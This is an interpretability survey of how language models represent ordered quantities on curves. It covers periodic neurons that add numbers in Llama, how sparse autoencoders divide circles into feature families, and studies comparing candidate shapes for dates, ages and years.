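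The copied activity also distinguished a total of 3 from a total of 15, although both correspond to March. These totals would be the same point on a circle of months, so the model can't have added by rotating that circle. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity still gave the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

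### Twenty-eight neurons in six groups

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output lies largely within the directions that hold the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. With the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The researchers then removed either the 28 neurons or all the others in this MLP, leaving the rest of the model intact:

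| Task | Intact | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Hours, offsets up to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Weekdays, offsets up to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, offsets up to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |

Removing the 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the other 99.8%. It also hurt the model's performance on reworded versions of the questions.

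Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers checked whether the neurons' outputs follow the same periods by training probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The two probes for each period define a plane, and each neuron's output lined up best with the plane for the same period as its activity. This is good evidence for the waves because the researchers hadn't chosen the neurons for being periodic.

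A single neuron can still look like a heuristic. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a "gate" value and an "up" value. It usually sets a negative gate value close to zero, then multiplies the two values. For one neuron with period 5, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up value responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. Both conditions hold when adding six hours to 15:00 or eleven hours to 10:00. A researcher who looked only at this neuron could reasonably describe it as a rule about two remainders.

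By Feucht and colleagues' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the hours task in this way, with the gate reading mostly one number and the up value reading mostly the other. Multiplying the two values may be how the model adds angles. If A is the angle for the starting hour and B the angle for the offset, then

cos A · cos B = ½cos(A + B) + ½cos(A − B)

−sin A · sin B = ½cos(A + B) − ½cos(A − B).

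Each product depends partly on the difference between the two numbers, which doesn't help with addition. If one neuron computes the first product and another the second, these parts cancel and leave cos(A + B). This is the identity Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected. The real neurons don't follow this scheme exactly, because the gate removes most negative values and many neurons include both numbers in both sums, as all 28 do in plain addition.

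### Adding 18 and 4 on four circles

The question "four hours after 18:00" shows what each group contributes. On a circle with period T, each unit is 360/T degrees, so adding two numbers means adding their angles:

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Total, less full turns | Numbers at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
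| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, … |

Each neuron in a group has an arrow in the plane for its period. The neuron's output weights fix the arrow's direction, and its length depends on the neuron's activity. Feucht and colleagues added up the arrows that the model produced for this question, and in all four groups the sum pointed close to the correct angle. When they kept the offset fixed and stepped through the starting hours, the summed arrow of the six period-5 neurons turned around the circle, pointing roughly to the right place each time. The same method is used to calculate the population vector in a monkey's motor cortex.

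The circle for period 2 separates neighbouring numbers much more sharply than the circle for period 10, which also determines whether a number is even. Suppose each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between a candidate answer and the correct one, and the model averages the four cosines. The correct answer, 22, scores 1 and its neighbour 23 scores 0.27. Without the circle for period 2, the neighbour's score would rise to 0.69. In the model, removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

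These 28 neurons are therefore better described as samples of a few waves than as separate heuristics. Each neuron has its own pattern of inputs, but each pattern repeats with one of six periods, and neurons with the same period together represent an angle.

The evidence from layer 18 doesn't replace the whole bag of heuristics. It covers only addition in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues identified thousands of neurons across 16 layers of the closely related Llama 3 8B, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Later layers, which have to turn angles into the name of a number or a month, may work differently. Researchers also still use the older description. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the heuristic neurons and compares them across symbols, text and code.

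### What the waves don't explain

The four circles fit 2 and 22 (02:00 and 22:00 on a clock) equally well. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 could distinguish the two, but they were almost inactive on this question. Something outside the 28 neurons presumably rules out 02:00.

Larger sums raise a similar problem. 100 is a multiple of all six periods, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This would explain why activity copied from month questions sometimes produced answers that were 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it works with months. Plain addition does require the hundreds, so the model must represent them in some other way, perhaps through the steady rise in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. When only the 28 neurons remained in the MLP, most of the additional errors involved two large numbers. The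 researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

The researchers don't know how the model converts 14 to February, the step where many of its errors arise. They also do not claim to understand how it numbers the weekdays. When they copied activity from weekday questions into plain sums, the totals came out as if Monday were 5. But steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2.

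Steering is the most direct test of whether the model uses the waves, and its results are mixed. The researchers took the sine and cosine directions they had found for plain addition, set them to the angles for a chosen total, and checked whether the model gave the matching month, weekday or hour. Averaged over many questions, it did, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. The results also varied between questions, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January".

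Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, presents the steering as proof that the model computes with these circles. But it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote about the enlarged circles, which seems to fit the evidence better. Later layers can evidently read a total from these directions, but at normal strength other activity appears to outweigh them. Removing the 28 neurons gives stronger evidence that the model uses the circles because it doesn't require unnaturally large activity, although it doesn't separate the effect of the waves from whatever else those neurons contribute.

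### Circles that a model doesn't calculate with

In Llama, the circle of months appears at the word "August" throughout the model, and a circle for the answer appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25. But Feucht and colleagues couldn't find the circle of months at the last token in layer 18, where the model combines the month with the offset. Moving the point at "August" therefore probably changes the answer by giving the model a different number to add.

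The circles for numbers need the same scrutiny, since even an LSTM that can't use them to identify a last digit has the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. To study where usable circles come from, Fu and colleagues trained transformers on altered text and tested how well a linear classifier could read remainders from the vectors for numbers. The classifier did much worse when they swapped numbers between passages or allowed only two numbers per passage. Ordinary text can therefore produce usable circles through the words and other numbers that appear around each number, without teaching the model to add.

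Training on addition can also produce circles, but doesn't always. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition. Circles formed when answers spanned several three-digit tokens, which required the model to compute each token modulo 1,000. When the answer was a single token, the model could add in several ways, and whether circles formed depended on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training.

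A curve can also represent a different quantity from the one a researcher is looking for. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit might be a by-product of how the model represents 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. For each quantity, they checked whether a probe can find it, whether its values form a recognisable shape, whether the shape represents that quantity rather than another, and whether the model's output depends on it.

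To answer the third question, they removed the directions for related quantities, which they had listed in advance, and fitted the shape again. If the evidence for the shape grew stronger, the quantity "owned" it. Otherwise, the shape was "inherited". They ran the test for each combination of model, layer, quantity and method of preparing the data:

- 81% of the 1,330 shapes they tested were inherited, and only 46 combinations met all four criteria.
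- All 338 comparisons that clearly favoured one shape selected either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number.
- Changing only the directions of the shape had about 61% of the effect of changing all the directions the probe had found, with at most five dimensions instead of a typical nine.

The 81% is partly a result of arithmetic itself, because a quantity that depends entirely on another will normally count as inherited. Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, so ownership is more useful for labeling a curve than for judging whether the model uses it. Kumar and colleagues did not move activity along the shapes, so their results don't show whether the model uses position along them to calculate.

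### Comparison along straight lines

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The numbers lie on a curve in layer 13, but the model appears to use only one direction of it. Changing the activity along that direction was enough to change which number the model chose.

An attention head in the next layer copies the first number to the token for the second. The model then has the sum

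v₁·f₁(first number) + v₂·f₂(second number),

where v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions and each f is a value that follows the size of the number. Every pair of numbers is thus a point on a flat plane. A straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. When the researchers moved the activity around this plane, the model's choice changed as the line predicts.

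Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the number of characters remaining in a line with the length of the next word in a similar way, and its representations of those two quantities are also nearly at right angles. Its earlier comparison of the character count with the line width is different because it has to detect when the count comes within a few characters of the width. A curve helps with that, but finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order.

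Six neurons in Qwen's layer 14 MLP respond to limited regions of the plane rather than applying the straight line directly. Some compare the two numbers only within a certain range, and others mainly identify the range. Six neurons in the next layer combine these local results into an answer that holds for the full range of numbers. When Hindupur and colleagues held these twelve neurons at their original activity, changing the position on the plane had much less effect on the answer.

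These local neurons are as narrow as many members of a feature family, but they divide up a flat plane, so a set of narrow units is not enough to show that a curve underlies them. The experiments show that the straight directions are sufficient to control the answer, but not that they are necessary, since the model might still choose correctly in another way without them. The study also covers only one operation, and the researchers relied partly on distributed alignment search, which can find directions that control an output without being the ones the model normally uses.

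### Giving a model the helix in advance

If a model adds with a helix, training it to use one should help it learn to add. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao found that a training penalty that pulls numbers towards a helix improved addition at every model size tested, from 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters. When fine-tuned, a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 90% accuracy on new sums about five times sooner with the penalty than without it.

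In the controls, a helix with the numbers in scrambled order made learning worse, even though it had the same number of dimensions and the same penalty weight. The correct helix helped with addition but hurt multiplication, which fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that a helix described multiplication poorly.

The right geometry isn't enough for a model to do arithmetic. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the geometry of numbers and months formed long before the model could count forward through them. Imposing the helix on a trained model while it answered questions, without further training, didn't help either. The penalty helped most while the model was still learning to add, when the rest of the network could adapt to the helix, and it reduced accuracy once the model had learned.

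## Studies of how feature dictionaries divide a curve

Researchers fit a feature dictionary to an existing model, so the fitting could produce a family of narrow features even if the model's activations vary smoothly along a curve.

### Why an SAE cuts up a circle

Suppose that a model's activity lies on a circle of radius 1, and that the directions of an SAE's features divide the circle evenly. The SAE can reproduce any point exactly by combining the two nearest directions. Some SAEs pay a penalty on the total activity of their features, and others limit how many can be active at once. Extra features help under either rule:

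| Features around the circle | 4 | 8 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total activity with two features active | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Average squared error with one feature active | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

With four features, a point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs an activity of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With 24, the two nearest directions are so close to the point that the total is close to 1. The penalty on total activity therefore favours local features, even though this circle has no natural divisions.

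Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, until dozens tiled the circle.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a few features act as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch and is inactive elsewhere. For example, each month might have its own feature. In dilution, every point activates several features, neighbouring points share some of them, and the family is much larger than the curve's dimensions require. For example, the months might have thirty features, with five active for any one month.

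They count a curve as compactly captured if the group has no more features than the curve has embedding dimensions, so at most two for a circle and three for a helix. This is slightly too strict for a circle centred on zero. SAE features can't have negative activity, so two features can reach only the points between their directions, and covering the whole circle takes at least three features.

The SAE can reconstruct the curve well in all three cases, but individual features reveal different amounts about it. Goodfire gives the example of temperature in Llama-3.1-8B, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either that the feature is part of a temperature scale.

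To find out when each case occurs, Bhalla and colleagues first made artificial data. They used six versions of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), 48 in all. Each version had its own randomly oriented subspace in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, chosen at random. They then trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

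Compact capture was best with about four active features. With more, several redundant features covered each region, and with three, the only lower setting tested, unrelated shapes shared features. The peak at four is surprising because four of these shapes need between ten and eleven coordinates on average, more than four active features can supply. Groups of related features stood out most clearly with roughly 8 to 16 active features, a range that includes the number of coordinates needed.

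The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 features and differed mainly in how they limited feature activity. To trace each curve, the researchers used prompts that varied one quantity, such as age in "They are {age} years old". Other quantities included colours, temperatures, weekdays and years. For each curve, they picked features one at a time, always taking the one that explained most of what was left, and measured how well the chosen features alone reproduced the curve.

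The reconstruction kept improving as features were added, well past the curve's embedding dimension, before it levelled off, so Bhalla and colleagues concluded that these SAEs dilute curves. They averaged this result over all the curves and SAE types, which could hide exceptions. But under dilution, a family often has about ten times as many features as the curve has dimensions, and the extra feature that a centred circle needs can't explain a gap that large.

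The type of SAE also affected the shape of the pieces. Around the ring of weekdays, SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features divided the space by angle, while those that penalise total activity divided it with straight boundaries. Features from different SAEs matched poorly in direction but strongly in how their activity varied along one particular curve, so the SAEs had evidently cut up the same curve in different ways.

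However, an SAE doesn't produce an orderly family for every quantity. Bassi and Tomar examined the 20 features that varied most with a number's order of magnitude in each of several layers of two Gemma 2 models. Up to 12 of the 20 were selective, meaning their peak was over three times their average, but their tuning curves were erratic, and none rose or fell steadily with magnitude. The same dictionaries' features for bracket nesting depth included a sharp detector for depth zero, some that rose steadily with depth and others that peaked at particular depths. The order in a family must therefore come at least partly from the model.

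### Last digits and decades

A feature family can include features that are each active at many separate points on the curve. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained represented years with some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The year 1987 would activate a feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. With ten digit features and twenty decade features, an SAE could distinguish 200 years.

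A last-digit feature is narrow in that it responds to one digit in ten, but it is active at many separate points in the sequence of years. It is closer to a sample from a circle with a period of ten, like the neurons that add numbers in Llama.

The tokenizer may also explain this division. Llama 3 models split a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded activity at the last token, where a last-digit feature could be responding to the current token and a decade feature to information copied from the previous one. If so, the division comes from the tokenizer, not from the SAE or how the model represents time.

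### Grouping features that switch on together

If an SAE scatters a curve over many features, researchers need a way to regroup those features. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because features for the same curve need not be similar. In compact capture, the features that act as coordinates may be at right angles, and in shattering, features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Engels and colleagues still found the weekdays this way, probably because a chain of similar neighbours can connect opposite sides of a ring if the family is dense enough.

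Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features switch on together and which exclude each other. They record only whether each feature is active (s = +1) or not (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j affect each other's chances when all the other features stay fixed. If feature j switches on, the odds that feature i is active are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 makes the odds about seven times higher, and a coupling of −0.5 makes them seven times lower.

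A simple correlation can mislead. For example, features for wind and temperature may often be active together just because both occur in weather reports. If the SAE also has a feature for weather reports, the model can account for the correlation through that feature, leaving the coupling between wind and temperature close to zero.

The signs of the couplings also help to distinguish the three cases, since they should be mostly positive in compact capture, mostly negative in shattering and mixed in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues score a group by averaging the signs over all its pairs. Haiku's ten character-count features form 45 pairs, nine of them neighbours. If the neighbours had positive couplings and all the other pairs negative ones, the score would be (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. That points towards shattering, but shattering also requires far more features than dimensions, and this family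 has only ten features for six dimensions. The clearest known family therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

The researchers cluster features into groups by the size of their couplings and ignore the sign, so two features that exclude each other count as related. They then check that each group's activity lies mostly in a few dimensions.

One study compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while the similarity of the features' directions and the ordinary correlation of their activity did not. However, the test was small, and the nine features were chosen in advance. A much simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, also separated the groups clearly.

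When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error or imprecision in a scientific context. The researchers present this uncertainty manifold as a hypothesis, and the evidence so far is only about how its features are arranged.

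Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution". In practice they find dilution, which is the hardest case for the method because mixed couplings don't form clear groups.

### How a larger dictionary spends its features

Researchers often respond to missing concepts by training a larger SAE. Michaud and colleagues asked whether the extra features would go to new concepts or just divide familiar curves more finely. They treated training as a problem of allocation. If concept i occurs with probability pᵢ and the SAE gives it nᵢ features, the expected loss is

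Σ pᵢ · L(nᵢ),

where L(n) is the loss that remains on a concept with n features. This assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy separate subspaces, neither of which is strictly true in practice.

One feature is enough to represent a concept that is simply present or absent. If all concepts are like this, an SAE with N features learns the N most common ones. When a concept lies on a curve, each extra feature may reduce the loss a little. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss from a curve represented by n features falls as n^(−β), so a small β means a long series of small gains. They also assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), so a larger α means that rare concepts are rarer still.

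The best allocation makes one more feature equally useful everywhere, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, the most common curves take up a fixed share of the features however large the SAE becomes, and the number of concepts grows only as N^(1/γ). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, the most common curve would eventually take up about 34% of the features, and an SAE ten times larger would find only about five times as many concepts.

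A single curve can take up most of an SAE's features. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common concept a curve and all the others simply present or absent. With β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. Nearly all the other features divided up the curve.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the curve. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and for the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 features. But when the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAE switched to something like compact capture, and the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

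A likely reason is that a feature in these SAEs switches on when a weighted sum passes a fixed threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a feature with a threshold of 0.9 responds within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, it responds within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never responds. Narrow tiles therefore work badly when intensity varies, as it does in real models. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that larger SAEs won't waste most of their features on curves. The dilution in Llama suggests that real curves can still take more than two features per dimension, perhaps because they ripple through extra dimensions, an effect the researchers did not test.

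Their evidence from real SAEs is inconclusive. In two SAEs for Gemma 2, the frequency of the i-th most active feature fell roughly as i^(−0.57) and i^(−0.74). The researchers took this to imply an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and the problem much less likely. Features that divide a curve would also distort these frequencies.

They also checked whether features had near-duplicates, which would be expected if thousands of features lay on one curve. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few features did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each such feature was never active in over 250 million tokens. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE for the image network InceptionV1, but they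 may have been copies of the same feature. This test can detect only extreme crowding. Features spaced evenly around a circle don't reach a similarity of 0.97 until there are 26 of them, so an SAE could divide many curves into ten or twenty pieces each without the test detecting it.

Haiku's character-count features had similar tuning curves in crosscoders of three sizes, which is evidence that a dictionary can stop dividing a curve more finely as it grows. Two features for each of the six dimensions would give twelve, close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found. That may be a coincidence, because the ten features have overlapping, bump-shaped tuning curves and are not pairs of opposite directions.

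### Looking for the subspace directly

Gurnee and colleagues hoped for dictionary methods that would find geometric structures without labels. One approach is to change what a single feature can detect. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the weighted sum in each feature with a quadratic formula, which in its general form is

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

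Here x is the model's activity, each v is a direction and each λ is a weight. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are the axes of the plane that contains the months, and both weights are 1. Then z is the squared distance from the centre, which is the same for every month. One quadratic feature can therefore signal that a month is present, and its two directions define the plane in which to look for the circle.

The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of numbers in x instead of the numbers themselves. Because these products are the same for x and −x, a quadratic feature alone can't distinguish opposite points on a circle. Researchers have to project the activity onto the plane to see which month it represents. Dooms and Gauderis found planes from the autoencoder's weights alone. In one plane, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle.

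Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small version of Qwen 3.5 in a larger study, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They compared features that use a single direction, features that combine a few directions, and features with no limit on the number of directions. Allowing more directions improved reconstruction in every layer they tested. Most of the features that combined a few directions needed no more than five dimensions, but the unrestricted features used many, so the low figure partly reflects the limit the researchers imposed.

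Many of the structures Dooms and colleagues found weren't curves. One feature was active for references to the United States, and the tokens for these references formed separate clusters. Another was active for "de" in names, and these uses lay between the English "of" in "Joan of Arc" and unrelated uses of "de". The method finds small subspaces, but researchers still have to check whether the activity in them is continuous. Dooms and colleagues left interventions to future work.

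Their comparison of different autoencoders shows more clearly how much the tool matters. When they varied only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, but the subspace that all the features spanned agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. As with the SAEs for Llama, the structure was much more stable than its division into features.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, takes a different approach that needs labels but no dictionary. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as a year, but Modell's probe also chooses which function of the year to predict. It searches for the smooth function f and weights w that make

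(f(year) − w·x − b)²

as small as possible on average, with penalties against overfitting. It then looks for the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it finds the direction u in the model's activity that goes with each function. The curve is then

u₁·f₁(year) + u₂·f₂(year) + …

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. The most predictable function was almost the year itself, and the later ones had more bends. Modell then rotated the top five functions to make each one close to zero for as many years as possible, and the rotated functions separated the decades. The same procedure on 17,381 places in the United States turned 32 smooth functions of latitude and longitude into functions that mostly picked out individual states.

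This is the most direct demonstration that narrow features can be a choice of coordinates. The rotation leaves the information unchanged, so the same five-dimensional activity can be described by a few broad functions or by a family of functions for individual decades. A preference for sparse values is enough to produce the second description.

Modell also steered along the curve by adding the vector for a target year, multiplied by 100, to the activity at the end of a work's title. Across 1,400 works, Modell measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. Steering raised this probability most around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. It worked much better for some target years than for others. The result supports the claim that later layers read a year from these directions, but it doesn't show that they calculate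 with the curve.

The probe works only for a quantity someone has already thought of, so it would miss a structure like the uncertainty manifold. For a large model, it may also need tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### What a feature count measures

The number of features in a family is a poor measure of how many concepts a model represents, because it also depends on the penalty, the size of the dictionary and how common the quantity is in the training text. In the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, counting features would overstate the number of concepts more than thirtyfold. A low count can also mislead, because an SAE that uses its features on common curves leaves out rarer concepts.

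A feature count that stays the same across dictionary sizes and types is more informative than one that varies, because it suggests that something about the curve limits how finely it is worth dividing. The dimension of the subspace is usually a better guide than the feature count to how much space a quantity takes up, but the dimension also depends on how the researcher measures it.

The complexity of the computation depends on whether the interactions between features follow one pattern, as they roughly do for Haiku's character counts and line widths. Researchers cannot tell this from either number, so they have to examine the weights that connect the features or intervene on the model.

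## Surveys of other ordered quantities in language models

Researchers have reported ordered shapes for many quantities besides weekdays, months and counts. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, fitting several candidate shapes to the same activity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity, the average that a model expects from a series of random numbers.

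| Quantity | Model | How measured | Shape (intrinsic dimension) | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 | PCA after an SAE (Modell and colleagues) | Open curve (1) | Arrangement |
| Years of historical events | Five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Shape comparison (Tiblias and colleagues) | Semicircle (1) | Arrangement |
| Dates | The same five, and an OpenAI embedding model | Shape comparison; PCA | Loop (1) | Arrangement; one model depends on the subspace |
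| Age | Llama-3.1-8B | Curve through averages (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Open curve (1) | Arrangement; steering close to the output |
| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts that vary the temperature (Bhalla and colleagues) | Open curve (1) | Arrangement |
| Colour | OpenAI embedding model | PCA (Modell and colleagues) | Loop (1) | Arrangement |
| US states | Word embeddings, text embeddings and a language model | PCA (Karkada and colleagues) | Curved sheet (2) | Arrangement |
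| Cities | Three small models | Shape comparison (Tiblias and colleagues) | Sphere (2) | Arrangement |
| Token position | GPT-2 | PCA of its position vectors | Helix (1) | Arrangement |
| Expected average of random numbers | Llama-3.2-1B | PCA, probes and steering (Sarfati and colleagues) | Open curve (1) | Arrangement and continuity; steering in the last layer |

### Comparing candidate shapes

Multi-dimensional scaling turns a list of distances into a set of points, like drawing a map from a table of distances between towns. In the supervised version, a researcher chooses a shape, which fixes an ideal distance between any two values. The researcher then looks for a linear projection of the model's activity that reproduces those distances.

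Dates, for example, can be numbered from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. If two dates are δ apart, the ideal distance between them is δ on a line, 2·sin(90°·δ) on a semicircle, and 2·sin(180°·δ) on a circle. For the circle, δ is replaced by 1 − δ if that is smaller.

| Shape | 1 January to 2 July | 1 January to 13 December |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Semicircle | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| Circle | 2.00 | 0.31 |
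| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratios matter, because the projection can stretch or shrink everything. The circle is easy to tell from the others, but the line and the semicircle differ much less. The researchers measure the misfit on activity that they did not use for the fit:

stress = Σ (distance after projection − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)².

They report −log(stress), so a higher score is better. With natural logarithms, a stress of 0.1 scores 2.3.

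Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: the four above, logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle, and a ring with distances counted in steps. Their prompts described three people and ended with a cue such as "The oldest is", so the answer was always one of three names. These are the winners at the last token of the prompt in five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters:

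| Quantity | Winning shape | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Circle | 2.5–3.3 |
| Historical events, 1900–2000 | Semicircle | 2.0–2.6 |
| Durations, one day to four years | Logarithmic line | 2.8–3.4 |
| Frequencies, daily to every six years | Logarithmic line | 3.7–3.9 |
| Time of day | Circle in four models, semicircle in one | 1.1–1.5 |
| Dates, when the question is about seasons | Clusters | 6.0–8.5 |

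The agreement between models is good evidence for arrangement, but the fit for the time of day is poor. For comparison, randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.5 in a control on durations. Several shapes scored nearly as well as the best one, so the researchers resampled the data 500 times to separate them. Resampling can show that a lead is consistent, but these leads are still small. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several valid arrangements of the same quantity at once.

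The last row of the table shows that the shape depends on the question as well as the quantity. The same dates formed a circle when the model had to find the earliest one, but formed clusters when it had to find the person born in summer.

It is less clear that the models use the circle to answer. Finding the earliest date in a year requires an order with a beginning and an end, whereas a circle puts 1 January next to 31 December. Qwen2.5-3B had the best circle of the five models but answered 36% of the date questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from picking a name at random. Llama-3.2-3B had a worse circle and answered 81% correctly. The quality of the circle fit correlated with accuracy (rank correlation 0.51) only in the three Llama models, which performed above chance.

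The researchers also added random noise to the activity at the date in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in two dimensions found by the method lowered accuracy, while noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model needs something in those two dimensions, but it doesn't show the shape of the code stored there, because noise would disrupt a code of any shape.

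### Whether large values crowd together

The logarithmic line fit durations and frequencies best, so long intervals lie closer together than their lengths would suggest. Tiblias and colleagues connect this to a 2025 report by AlquBoj and colleagues that language models compress numbers logarithmically. They warn that the result may be an artefact, since their labels were logarithmically spaced. A week is 7 days, a month is about 4 weeks and a year is 12 months, so a model that placed the words "day", "week", "month" and "year" at equal steps would fit a logarithmic scale fairly well.

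The evidence on plain numbers is mixed. The tuning curves of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count features widen as the count grows, which suggests compression. But the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the numbers 0 to 99 has fixed periods and a steady rise, so equal differences between numbers give equal steps along it. Both findings could be right, because compression may appear mainly over ranges that span several orders of magnitude, and a model can represent numbers in more than one way.

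Accounts of how years are spaced also differ. In GPT-2, recent years are further apart than early ones. The theory of Karkada and colleagues instead assumes that only the interval between two years matters, so the spacing should be the same throughout the century. In the shape comparison, the plain semicircle outperformed the logarithmic one in all five models. This doesn't settle whether the spacing is even, because the logarithmic candidate would squeeze recent years together, which is the opposite of the spacing in GPT-2.

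### Age, temperature and colour

Ages and temperatures usually appear in text as numerals, so a curve for age could be the same curve as the one for numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues used questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" and recorded activity late in the model, just before it produces a number. Steering along the curve worked better than steering in a straight line, as it did for weekdays. In the reverse test, from outputs to activity, ages gave the weakest match of the four quantities. The R² between the path found and the curve was 0.47 for ages and 0.78 for letters of the alphabet, while a straight line scored 0.24 and 0.23 respectively.

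A researcher could check for this confusion by comparing "40 years old" with "40 degrees" and "40 pages". The historical events come closer to such a test. One prompt reads "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", so the model has to supply the year. The events were still in order.

There is less evidence on temperature. Bhalla and colleagues traced a curve for it. *Visualize cyclical structure in Llama model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes arcs for temperature and age, based on prompts that another language model wrote.

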